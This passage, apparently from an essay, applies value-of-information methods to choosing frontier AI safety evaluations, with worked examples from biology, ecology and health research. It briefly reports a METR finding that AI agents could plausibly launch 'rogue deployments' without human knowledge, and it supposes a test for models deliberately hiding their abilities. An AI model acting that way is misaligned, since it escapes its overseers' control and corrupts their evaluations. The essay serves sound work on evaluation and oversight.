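Publication takes time too. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial, run from June to August 2025, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with either help from AI models or only the internet. It found no significant difference in how many completed the whole series of tasks. The paper came out in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended. Anthropic alone released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in that time. With a half-life of six months, the finding would have lost half its relevance by publication. It may stay relevant for longer if the novices failed mainly because they lacked practice at the bench, which a better model can't easily supply.

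METR was faster with its first assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers 16 February to 16 March and came out on 19 May, 64 days after the period ended. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to stop. It expected this to change substantially within months. If a finding's relevance halves every six months, it loses about a fifth of its relevance in 64 days. Only about a third would be left by late 2026, when METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise.

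METR first prepared a private report for each company, so the companies didn't have to wait until May. The delay mattered more to governments and other outsiders, who also saw less. Each company could have details removed, and could leave the project unannounced until it approved the use of its private information. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It had less freedom over its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the evaluation before publication, although METR didn't change its conclusions as a result.

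Selective disclosure lowers the value of a test to people who don't see the withheld results. Suppose developers withhold every result that flags a model and, for unrelated commercial reasons, half of the results that clear one. With the evaluation from the release example, a published flag would raise an outsider's probability of danger from 5% to about 19%, but silence raises it only to 7.7%. A regulator with a threshold of 10% would therefore have acted if the flag had been published, but doesn't act on silence.

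The public record is also a poor guide to how much evaluations influence developers. If a worrying result leads a company to retrain a model or quietly postpone it, outsiders may never hear about the test. Likewise, the lack of a published VOI calculation doesn't prove that nobody has done one privately.

### Safeguards before the answer

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before establishing that its policy required them. The policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for its earlier models but could not do so for Claude Opus 4, and explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that a firm conclusion would take more study.

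The decision agrees with VOI if the probability of danger was above the threshold, because safeguards were the best choice on the evidence available. A developer that can add safeguards now and remove them later has no reason to delay the release until the test is finished.

In the release example, suppose the test takes up a quarter of the period in which the developer would use the model, and that the cost of safeguards and the possible loss are spread evenly over that period.

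| Plan | Expected cost, excluding the test itself |
|---|---|
| Release with safeguards and never test | 40 |
| Hold the model back, test it, then decide | 14.4 + cost of the delay |
| Release with safeguards and test meanwhile | 20.8 |

Under the last plan, the developer pays 10 for safeguards during the first quarter. It then acts on the test result for the other three quarters, at an expected cost of 0.75 × 14.4 = 10.8. Holding the model back is better only if the delay costs less than 6.4. The test still saves 19.2, even though the developer made its release decision before seeing the result.

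This advantage depends on the developer being willing to remove the safeguards. A company might find it awkward to announce that it was weakening its protections against biological weapons, however good the evidence. If it would never remove them, the test has no value for this decision. But running the safeguards early can show how often attackers get round them and how many legitimate users they obstruct, which are two of the hardest inputs to obtain for quantitative risk models. Anthropic gave learning from experience as one of its reasons for running them early.

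Anthropic's rule is to add protections unless it can rule out the danger. The rule is practical because nobody has to agree on a probability or a loss before applying it, but it is hard to decide what counts as ruling out the danger. A developer that took "rule out" literally would keep the safeguards whatever a test showed, so it would have no reason to pay for the test.

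## Simplified calculations tested on a choice between evaluations

A developer can find out without any arithmetic whether a test could change its safeguards, by asking what it would do after each possible result. This is the simplest of four reduced forms of VOI analysis, which all need fewer inputs than the full calculation and take hours or days, but introduce some error. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) want decision-makers to show that they understand a system before deploying it, and accept simplifications that are "true enough" for the decision at hand. A simplified method for choosing evaluations would meet that standard if it usually led to the same tests as the full calculation.

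### Would any result change the decision in time?

In the simplest form, a developer writes down the decision, its date, the options and what it would choose today. For each proposed test, it adds when the result would arrive and what it would do after each possible result. It drops the test if every result leads to today's choice, or if the result would come after the decision. The developer only has to describe its plans honestly, without estimating probabilities or losses.

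In *Identifying Decision-Relevant Uncertainty*, Runge (2020) explained the idea to scientists who advise on Chesapeake Bay. He asked whether they wanted to know if their predictions for 2025 had been right, or if people should be acting differently, because they would need to study different things to answer each question. Similarly, an AI developer that checks its forecast of a new model's scores may learn a lot about forecasting but nothing about whether to release the model.

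The analyst can make the question more precise by naming a trigger, the value of an uncertain quantity at which the best choice changes. *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research* (Woods, Schmitt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a health programme that is worth its cost if more than about 7% of patients respond to treatment. The best estimate is 10%, with a 95% range from 4% to 19%, so a study could plausibly find a figure below the trigger. If nobody thought a figure that low was plausible, a study of the response rate could not change the decision.

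Timing mattered in their real case, HIV self-testing in Malawi. A study of the programme's costs that could report within a year offered the most, about 67,000 disability-adjusted life years (years of healthy life lost) averted. A study of its outcomes offered about 12,000, and only if the programme ran while researchers collected the data.

Asking this question rules out some tests but doesn't rank the rest. In the example with the 7% trigger, even perfect knowledge of the response rate would avert only 59 disability-adjusted life years on average, which Woods and colleagues value at $17,800. A study that easily passes this screen could still cost far more than it is worth.

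People may also misjudge how they should react to a result. A developer that puts the chance of danger at 0.2% might sincerely promise to add safeguards if a test flags the model. But after a flag from the evaluation in the release example, the chance would still be only 0.9%, so the developer would keep a test it should have dropped. Defining the decision too narrowly causes the opposite error, discarding slow studies that could inform the next model.

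### Break-even analysis with a threshold probability

In break-even analysis, the analyst asks how likely danger would have to be before the developer added safeguards. This is the threshold probability, t, and using it means the analyst doesn't have to ask how bad a catastrophe would be. t could also come from a published risk threshold. The other inputs are the prior p, the sensitivity s and the specificity q.

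The analyst first calculates the probability of danger after a clear result and after a flag. If t lies outside these two figures, the test has no value. If t lies between them, the value of the test is

value ÷ C = min(1, p/t) − [ps + (1 − p)(1 − q) + p(1 − s)/t].

The first term is the developer's expected cost without the test, in units of the safeguards' cost C. The developer either pays C or accepts an expected loss of pL, which equals pC/t. The bracket is the expected cost of acting on the test. The developer pays C whenever the test flags a model, rightly or wrongly, and suffers the loss L whenever the test clears a dangerous model.

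A threshold still implies a judgment about the loss, since someone who names 4% is treating a catastrophe as 25 times as bad as the cost of safeguards. But people who can't agree on a threshold can instead work out for which thresholds an evaluation has value. At a prior of 5%, the evaluation from the release example has value for any threshold between 0.7% and 19%, because these are the probabilities of danger after a clear result and after a flag. The committee only has to agree that its threshold lies in that range.

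The value of perfect information is highest when the prior equals the threshold. Runge illustrates this with a decision about whether to build artificial spawning channels for sockeye salmon. Without channels, the fishery is worth $240 million. With them, it is worth $564 million if the salmon respond well and $135 million if they don't. At even odds, building is worth $349.5 million on average, and perfect information would raise that to $402 million, a gain of $52.5 million. The threshold, where the two options break even, is about a 24% chance of a good response, and perfect information would be worth about $79 million at that point. Information is therefore worth most when the options look equally good, which may not be when the facts are most uncertain.

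Break-even analysis is unreliable if the stated threshold isn't the one the developer would act on, or if the accuracy figures are guesses. Like the release example, it also assumes that safeguards are fully effective.

### Rapid and qualitative versions from health and ecology

Research funders have a similar problem to AI developers, because they must choose between proposals on a fixed timetable and seldom have a decision model for any of them. Glynn, Gc and colleagues, in *Rapid assessment of the need for evidence*, offer a calculation that relies mainly on information already in a funding application. It uses a single main outcome, such as deaths or a pain score, and nine inputs:

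- the outcome itself, and how patients fare on it now
- how much better the new treatment might be, with a range
- the smallest improvement that would justify switching
- the number of patients a year
- the study's cost and duration
- how long the findings will stay useful, and a discount rate.

The example is a trial of patient-led rehabilitation after shoulder surgery. A pilot study found that it improved a 100-point pain and disability score by 5.5 points, with a 95% range from 19.8 points better to 8.7 points worse. That leaves a 22% chance that the new approach is worse than the standard one. Across 9,000 patients a year, the expected loss from this uncertainty is 8,584 points annually, or about 123,000 over the 20 years for which the findings should stay useful. The trial would take four and a half years, which lowers the total to 87,727. It would cost £1.8 million, so the funder would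 pay about £21 per point, assuming the trial removed all the uncertainty. The applicants included the analysis in their proposal, and the funder accepted it.

Two of the inputs in this form account for the half-life problem. If findings about shoulder rehabilitation stayed useful for only five years, the same trial would leave six months to use them, and each point would cost nearly £500.

Measuring value in a single health outcome avoids putting a price on health but makes proposals hard to compare. Glynn (2019), in *Practical Methods to Support Research Prioritisation Decisions*, estimated that uncertainty about giving steroids after head injuries once led to an expected 39 deaths a year. A funder would need a common unit to compare those deaths with points of shoulder pain. The early version of the method was for outcomes that either happen or don't. It suited only two of the six past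 proposals he tried it on, and he had to extend it for the rest. An AI developer could use the single-outcome method for a harm such as ransomware, where people already count the victims. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the developer would lack the baseline and the pilot study that the method needs.

Ecologists often lack those as well. In another of Runge's examples, biologists had eight hypotheses about why a population of whooping cranes was failing to raise chicks, and seven strategies for helping them. A full analysis required predicting the result of each strategy under each hypothesis, 56 predictions in all, and giving each hypothesis a weight. Perfect information would have raised expected reproductive success from 0.185 to 0.232. About half of this gain would have come from learning whether black flies were the cause, but the biologists could hardly have known that share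 before making the predictions.

Runge, Rushing and colleagues (2023), in *A simplified method for value of information using constructed scales*, replace the predictions with two scores. Experts score how uncertain they are about something and how much it matters to the decision, then multiply the scores. The salmon example shows why two scores might be enough, since its EVPI of $52.5 million is the chance that building is a mistake (0.5) times the loss if it is ($105 million).

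*Elicited qualitative value of information scores for eastern black rail uncertainties* (Lawson and Lyons, 2023) describes a two-and-a-half-day workshop on a threatened marsh bird. Twenty-six participants scored nine hypotheses from 0 to 4 for uncertainty, 0 to 3 for relevance to management, and 0 to 3 for reducibility, or how far research could settle them. In *Using constructed value of information to evaluate research needs*, Martin, Fisher and colleagues (2025) multiplied only the scores for evidence and relevance. They plotted reducibility separately because its scale showed only order, not quantity.

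These scores can be unstable. In Davis, Eaton and colleagues' *Constructed value of information with iterative scoring and parametric uncertainty* (2026), experts on a declining falcon scored 13 hypotheses over two rounds. They could spread 100 points across several possible scores, and often split them between two neighbouring ones. The researchers compared the results with simulations in which each expert chose a single score. For a third of the combinations of hypothesis and round, the hypothesis's priority differed from the original result in about half of the simulations.

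The uncertainty scale has a further problem when applied to AI. Experts who are 95% sure that a model is harmless may give a low uncertainty score. In the release example, though, 95% is close to the point where the best action changes, so information has nearly its maximum value. Scorers would have to rate how close they are to changing their action, which requires at least a rough estimate of that point.

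### A priority score for doubts about a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Reviewers look for reasons to doubt it, and the developer then has to investigate those doubts in some order. Barrett, Fox and colleagues think the order matters more for frontier AI than in slower-moving fields, because systems change quickly and safety teams are short of time and resources (*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, 2025).

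They propose three steps. The developer first investigates doubts that challenge the logic of the argument. It next takes those that would force the widest changes to the system or the argument if confirmed. It ranks the rest by

score = (W₁ × probability + W₂ × impact) ÷ (W₃ × effort).

Probability is the chance that the investigation will confirm the doubt. Impact is how much confidence in the main claim would rise if the investigation refuted the doubt. The team judges effort on a scale from 0 to 1 and sets the three weights in advance.

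Their example is a claim that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its system offline within seven days. One doubt is that attacks sometimes go unnoticed for weeks. This doubt has a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6, so with all weights at 1 its score is (0.75 + 0.08)/0.6 = 1.38. The other doubt is that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure, and its score is (0.65 + 0.03)/0.8 = 0.85. The developer should therefore investigate detection first.

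This example doesn't really test the formula, because the doubt about detection is more probable, has more impact and takes less effort, so it comes first whatever the weights are. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a team with few resources could give effort more weight, but changing that weight, W₃, can never change the order because it divides every score by the same number.

Adding probability and impact is a more serious weakness. A doubt with a probability of 0.9, an effort of 0.6 and no impact would score 1.5 and rank first. The impact figures are much smaller than the probabilities, as the paper acknowledges, so they hardly affect the score unless the team gives them a large weight. Multiplying probability by impact would prevent this, because a doubt with no impact would score zero.

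The score also ignores whether a result would change the developer's decision. In the hypothetical example, refuting the doubt about detection would raise confidence in the claim from 17% to 25%, but a developer that wanted 95% would still hold back the system. Reaching 95% would require about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts of the argument. There is still a case for the method, since a developer that must eventually resolve every doubt mainly wants to find the fatal ones early. A doubt that is nearly sure to be confirmed then deserves a high score, even though there is little left to learn about it. Barrett and colleagues add that doubts can depend on one another, and a single evaluation may settle two of them, which the formula doesn't allow for.

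### A queue with 30 days to go

Suppose a developer has 30 days until it must decide how to release a model, and its staff have proposed four tests. (All the figures are illustrative.)

- A 90-day trial would measure how much the model helps novices with laboratory work.
- A repeat of an attack on the standard protections would show whether outsiders can get round them. Several outsiders already have.
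- Test A looks for one dangerous capability and takes 20 staff-days.
- Test B looks for a different danger and takes 10 staff-days.

The first form rules out the trial, which would finish 60 days too late, and the attack, whose result the developer already knows. The trial might still be worth starting for the next model, but it shouldn't take up the time left before this release.

Tests A and B need break-even analysis. Test A has a threshold of 0.04, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, as in the release example. Test B has a threshold of 0.1, a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The thresholds imply that a missed danger costs 25C for A and 10C for B, where C is the cost of the precaution that the test would inform. We assume for now that both precautions cost the same.

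The staff disagree about how likely each danger is. The worried group puts A's danger at 5% and B's at 30%, and the sceptical group puts them at 0.2% and 5%.

| | Prior | After a clear result | After a flag | Threshold | Value of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A, worried | 5% | 0.7% | 19% | 4% | 0.64C |
| Test A, sceptical | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.9% | 4% | 0 |
| Test B, worried | 30% | 8.7% | 77% | 10% | 0.09C |
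| Test B, sceptical | 5% | 1.2% | 30% | 10% | 0.265C |

The worried group has the same prior for A's danger as in the release example, where the evaluation was worth 25.6 and safeguards cost 40. To this group, test A is therefore worth 25.6/40 = 0.64 in units of C.

The sceptical group would release without the precaution, at an expected loss of 0.002 × 25C = 0.05C. It would ignore a flag from Test A, because the probability would still be below the threshold. Taking the precaution after every flag would cost about 0.2C, four times the most it could save.

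Without Test B, the worried group would take the precaution at a cost of C. With the test, its expected costs are 0.31C for precautions after flags and 0.06 × 10C = 0.6C from missed dangers, so the test is worth C − 0.31C − 0.6C = 0.09C. Without the test, the sceptical group has an expected loss of 0.05 × 10C = 0.5C. Acting on the test reduces that to 0.135C + 0.01 × 10C = 0.235C, so the test is worth 0.265C.

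Test A clearly comes first for the worried group, both in total and per staff-day. But only Test B has value for both groups.

The worried group gets little from Test B because the group's prior is so high. Even a negative result leaves the probability at 8.7%, just below the threshold. If the test's sensitivity were 0.76 instead of 0.8, it would have no value to this group. Test A would still be useful to them even if its sensitivity fell by much more.

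### Whose priors should decide?

With two testers, the developer can run both tests in the 30 days, and the disagreement matters much less. A single tester has about 21 working days, enough for A or B but not both, so the choice depends on how the developer combines the two groups' values.

| Rule | Test A | Test B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the two values | 0.32C | 0.18C | A |
| Average the priors, then calculate | 0.37C | 0.43C | B |
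| Highest value in the worst case | 0 | 0.09C | B |
| Smallest maximum regret | 0.265C | 0.55C | A |

Averaging the values treats each group as equally likely to be right. The developer can instead vary the weights to find where the choice changes. Test A has the higher weighted average as long as the worried group gets more than about a third of the weight. A committee that can't agree on exact weights may well agree on whether the worried group should get more than that.

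Averaging the priors reverses the order, although it looks like the same thing. As with the two forecasters' priors earlier, it gives a value higher than either side's own, here 0.43C for Test B. In *RE-ARMing salt marshes*, Stantial, Fournier and colleagues (2024) averaged experts' probabilities in a model of how fire affects marsh birds. They justified this partly by saying that the experts' opinions were closely aligned, but the two sides' opinions here are not.

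The worst-case rule chooses the test whose lowest value is highest. Its appeal is that both groups would agree to pay something for Test B. But the rule would still choose Test B if Test A were worth 50 times as much to the worried group, and a small error in Test B's sensitivity would make the rule rank the two tests equally. The rule is better for finding purchases that nobody objects to than for deciding how to spend a limited budget.

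A group's regret is the value it loses by not getting its preferred test. With Test B, the worried group loses 0.64C − 0.09C = 0.55C. With Test A, the sceptical group loses 0.265C. The regret rule therefore leads to Test A. With two tests and two groups, this rule always gives the same result as averaging the groups' values equally.

Adding a test can change which of the existing tests the regret rule chooses. Suppose someone adds a Test D that is worth 0.9C to the sceptical group and nothing to the worried one. The maximum regret of Test A rises to 0.9C, because choosing A now means the sceptical group forgoes D. The maximum regret is 0.64C for D and 0.635C for B, so the rule switches from A to B. Nobody has learned anything about A or B, and someone who wanted B could get it chosen by proposing D.

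Averaging the values with stated weights seems the best default, because anyone can see how much each person's beliefs count. The developer still has to decide what else the tester would do, because Test B leaves the tester at least 10 more days than Test A. If another test could be done in those days and had an average value of more than about 0.14C, Test B and that test together would be worth more than Test A.

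### Putting precautions on a common scale

The comparison so far assumes that C is the same for both precautions. It might not be, and the thresholds don't show whether it is, because a precaution that causes a day's delay and one that causes a year's delay can both have a threshold of 4%.

The developer therefore has to express each C in the same unit. Suppose the precaution is equivalent to two weeks of delay for Test A and four weeks for Test B. The worried group then values Test A at 0.64 × 2 = 1.28 weeks and Test B at 0.09 × 4 = 0.36 weeks. For the sceptical group, A is still worth nothing and B is worth 0.265 × 4 = 1.06 weeks. Averaged across the two groups, A is worth 0.64 weeks and B is worth 0.71, so B now comes first. B has the higher average whenever its precaution is equivalent to more than 1.8 times as much delay as A's. The worried group would still prefer A until the ratio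 passed about seven.

People can agree on weeks of delay more easily than on the cost of a catastrophe. But some precautions, such as refusing service to certain customers, don't delay anything, so someone must decide how many weeks of delay would be as bad as each of these.

The simplified calculation also assumes that a four-week delay is about twice as bad as a two-week delay. If a short delay is harmless and a long one loses the market, the developer can't multiply the harm from one week by the number of weeks. Decision analysts have a similar problem with utilities. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, there are two standard measures of VOI, the price someone would pay for the information and the increase in expected utility. Even within one decision, the two measures are guaranteed to rank sources of information in the same order only if the utility function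 is linear or exponential.

### How the four forms handle the features of frontier AI

| | Would any result change the decision in time? | Break-even analysis | Rapid or qualitative VOI | Safety-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-changing systems | Quick to repeat for each model | Needs a new prior and accuracy figures, but the threshold may carry over | Rapid VOI includes a useful life; the qualitative scales don't | No term for it; the team must rescore |
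| Short decision windows | Removes tests that finish late | Takes hours once the inputs exist, but needs a separate check on timing | Rapid VOI subtracts the study's duration; experts may need days to score | Favours low effort, but has no deadline |
| No agreed measure of catastrophe | Needs only the planned actions | Needs a threshold, and a common scale for precautions | Rapid VOI needs a countable outcome; a relevance score hides the judgement | Leaves out the size of the loss |
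| Disputed probabilities | Each group may drop different tests | Shows which disputes change the ranking | Averaged scores can hide a split | Needs one probability for each doubt |
| Few analysts | Needs none | One person with a spreadsheet | A free online tool for rapid VOI; a workshop for the scales | The safety-case team |

The first two forms fit a release decision best, and they work well in that order. Asking whether a test could change the decision takes minutes and needs no numbers, so the analyst has to estimate thresholds and accuracy only for the tests that could. Sensitivity is the hardest remaining input to estimate.

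Rapid VOI would suit a funder choosing between longer studies of harms that already occur. The qualitative scales are more useful before anyone has specified the options well enough to calculate anything. Rushing, Rubenstein and colleagues (2020) recommended them in *Using value of information to prioritize research needs for migratory bird management* for complex cases where a quantitative analysis isn't possible. When even the decision is unknown, forecasters can rank questions by belief-change scores.

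A scoring exercise can also lead to a proper model. The salt marsh fire project began with the qualitative scores described in *Qualitative value of information provides a transparent and repeatable method*, which ranked the frequency and season of burning highest and predation near the bottom. Stantial and colleagues then built a model around the frequency of fires and calculated how much monitoring an experiment would need. An AI institute could do the same, keeping the more laborious modelling for the few questions that scored highest.

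### False precision and tests that are easy to measure

Crude scores can look more exact than they are. A committee that sees 1.38 beside 0.85 may forget that all the inputs were guesses. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* asks assessors to rank uncertainties by both their size and their effect on the result, and it allows simple ordered scales. But it also warns that there is no theoretically justified way to combine categories defined only in words, such as "high" and "medium". Runge and colleagues try to solve this by building scales on which a score of 4 means twice as much as a 2, though the experts still have to use them that way.

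Crude inputs can still produce a good ranking. Pannell Discussions (2013), a blog on environmental economics, defends asking people to choose between ranges such as 6–10% and 11–15%, because the available information is usually too rough for well-chosen ranges to make the ranking noticeably worse. The queue supports this view. For the worried group, with the other inputs fixed, Test A stays ahead of Test B at any prior on A's danger between about 1.3% and 22%. Someone who could say only "a few per cent" would have got the order right. The analyst should report this range along with the 0.64C, so that the committee can see how wrong the guess could be before the choice changed.

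Dividing by effort favours tests that take little effort, which is reasonable if they are also informative. A greater danger is that scoring may also favour tests whose sensitivity is easy to estimate. Suppose the developer could also run a test to detect whether a model is deliberately hiding its abilities, but nobody can say how often the test would work. Leaving that test out of the ranking has the same effect as scoring it at zero.

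Break-even analysis can keep the hidden-abilities test in the comparison even when staff can't estimate its sensitivity. If the test has the same prior, threshold, specificity and precaution as Test A, it needs a sensitivity above 0.44 to beat Test B for the worried group. Staff may still be able to say whether the sensitivity is likely to be above or below 0.44. If they can't, the developer has a reason to study the test itself.

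A developer that refuses to score its tests still has to rank them, because one tester can't run A and B in the same 21 days. If it chooses by habit, seniority or whichever team asked first, it ranks them without giving a reason. Minelli and Baio observed that health research priorities mostly come from a consensus of experts and other interested parties, which tends to lack transparency and may give special interests too much influence. Some funders do score proposals. Glynn describes British panels that give scores from 0 to 10 based on a mixture of the applicants' record, the importance of the topic and value for money, and other funders that use traffic-light colours.

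He doesn't think any calculation can capture everything that matters in a research decision, and asks whether it gives people a useful place to start arguing. The queue does, because each group can see what its position depends on. The sceptical group can see that a flag would change its mind only if it thought A's danger was at least 112 times as bad as the precaution. The worried group can see that its support for Test B depends on a few points of sensitivity. Each could try to show that the other's figure is wrong, which would be harder if the developer had only announced that Test A was the priority.
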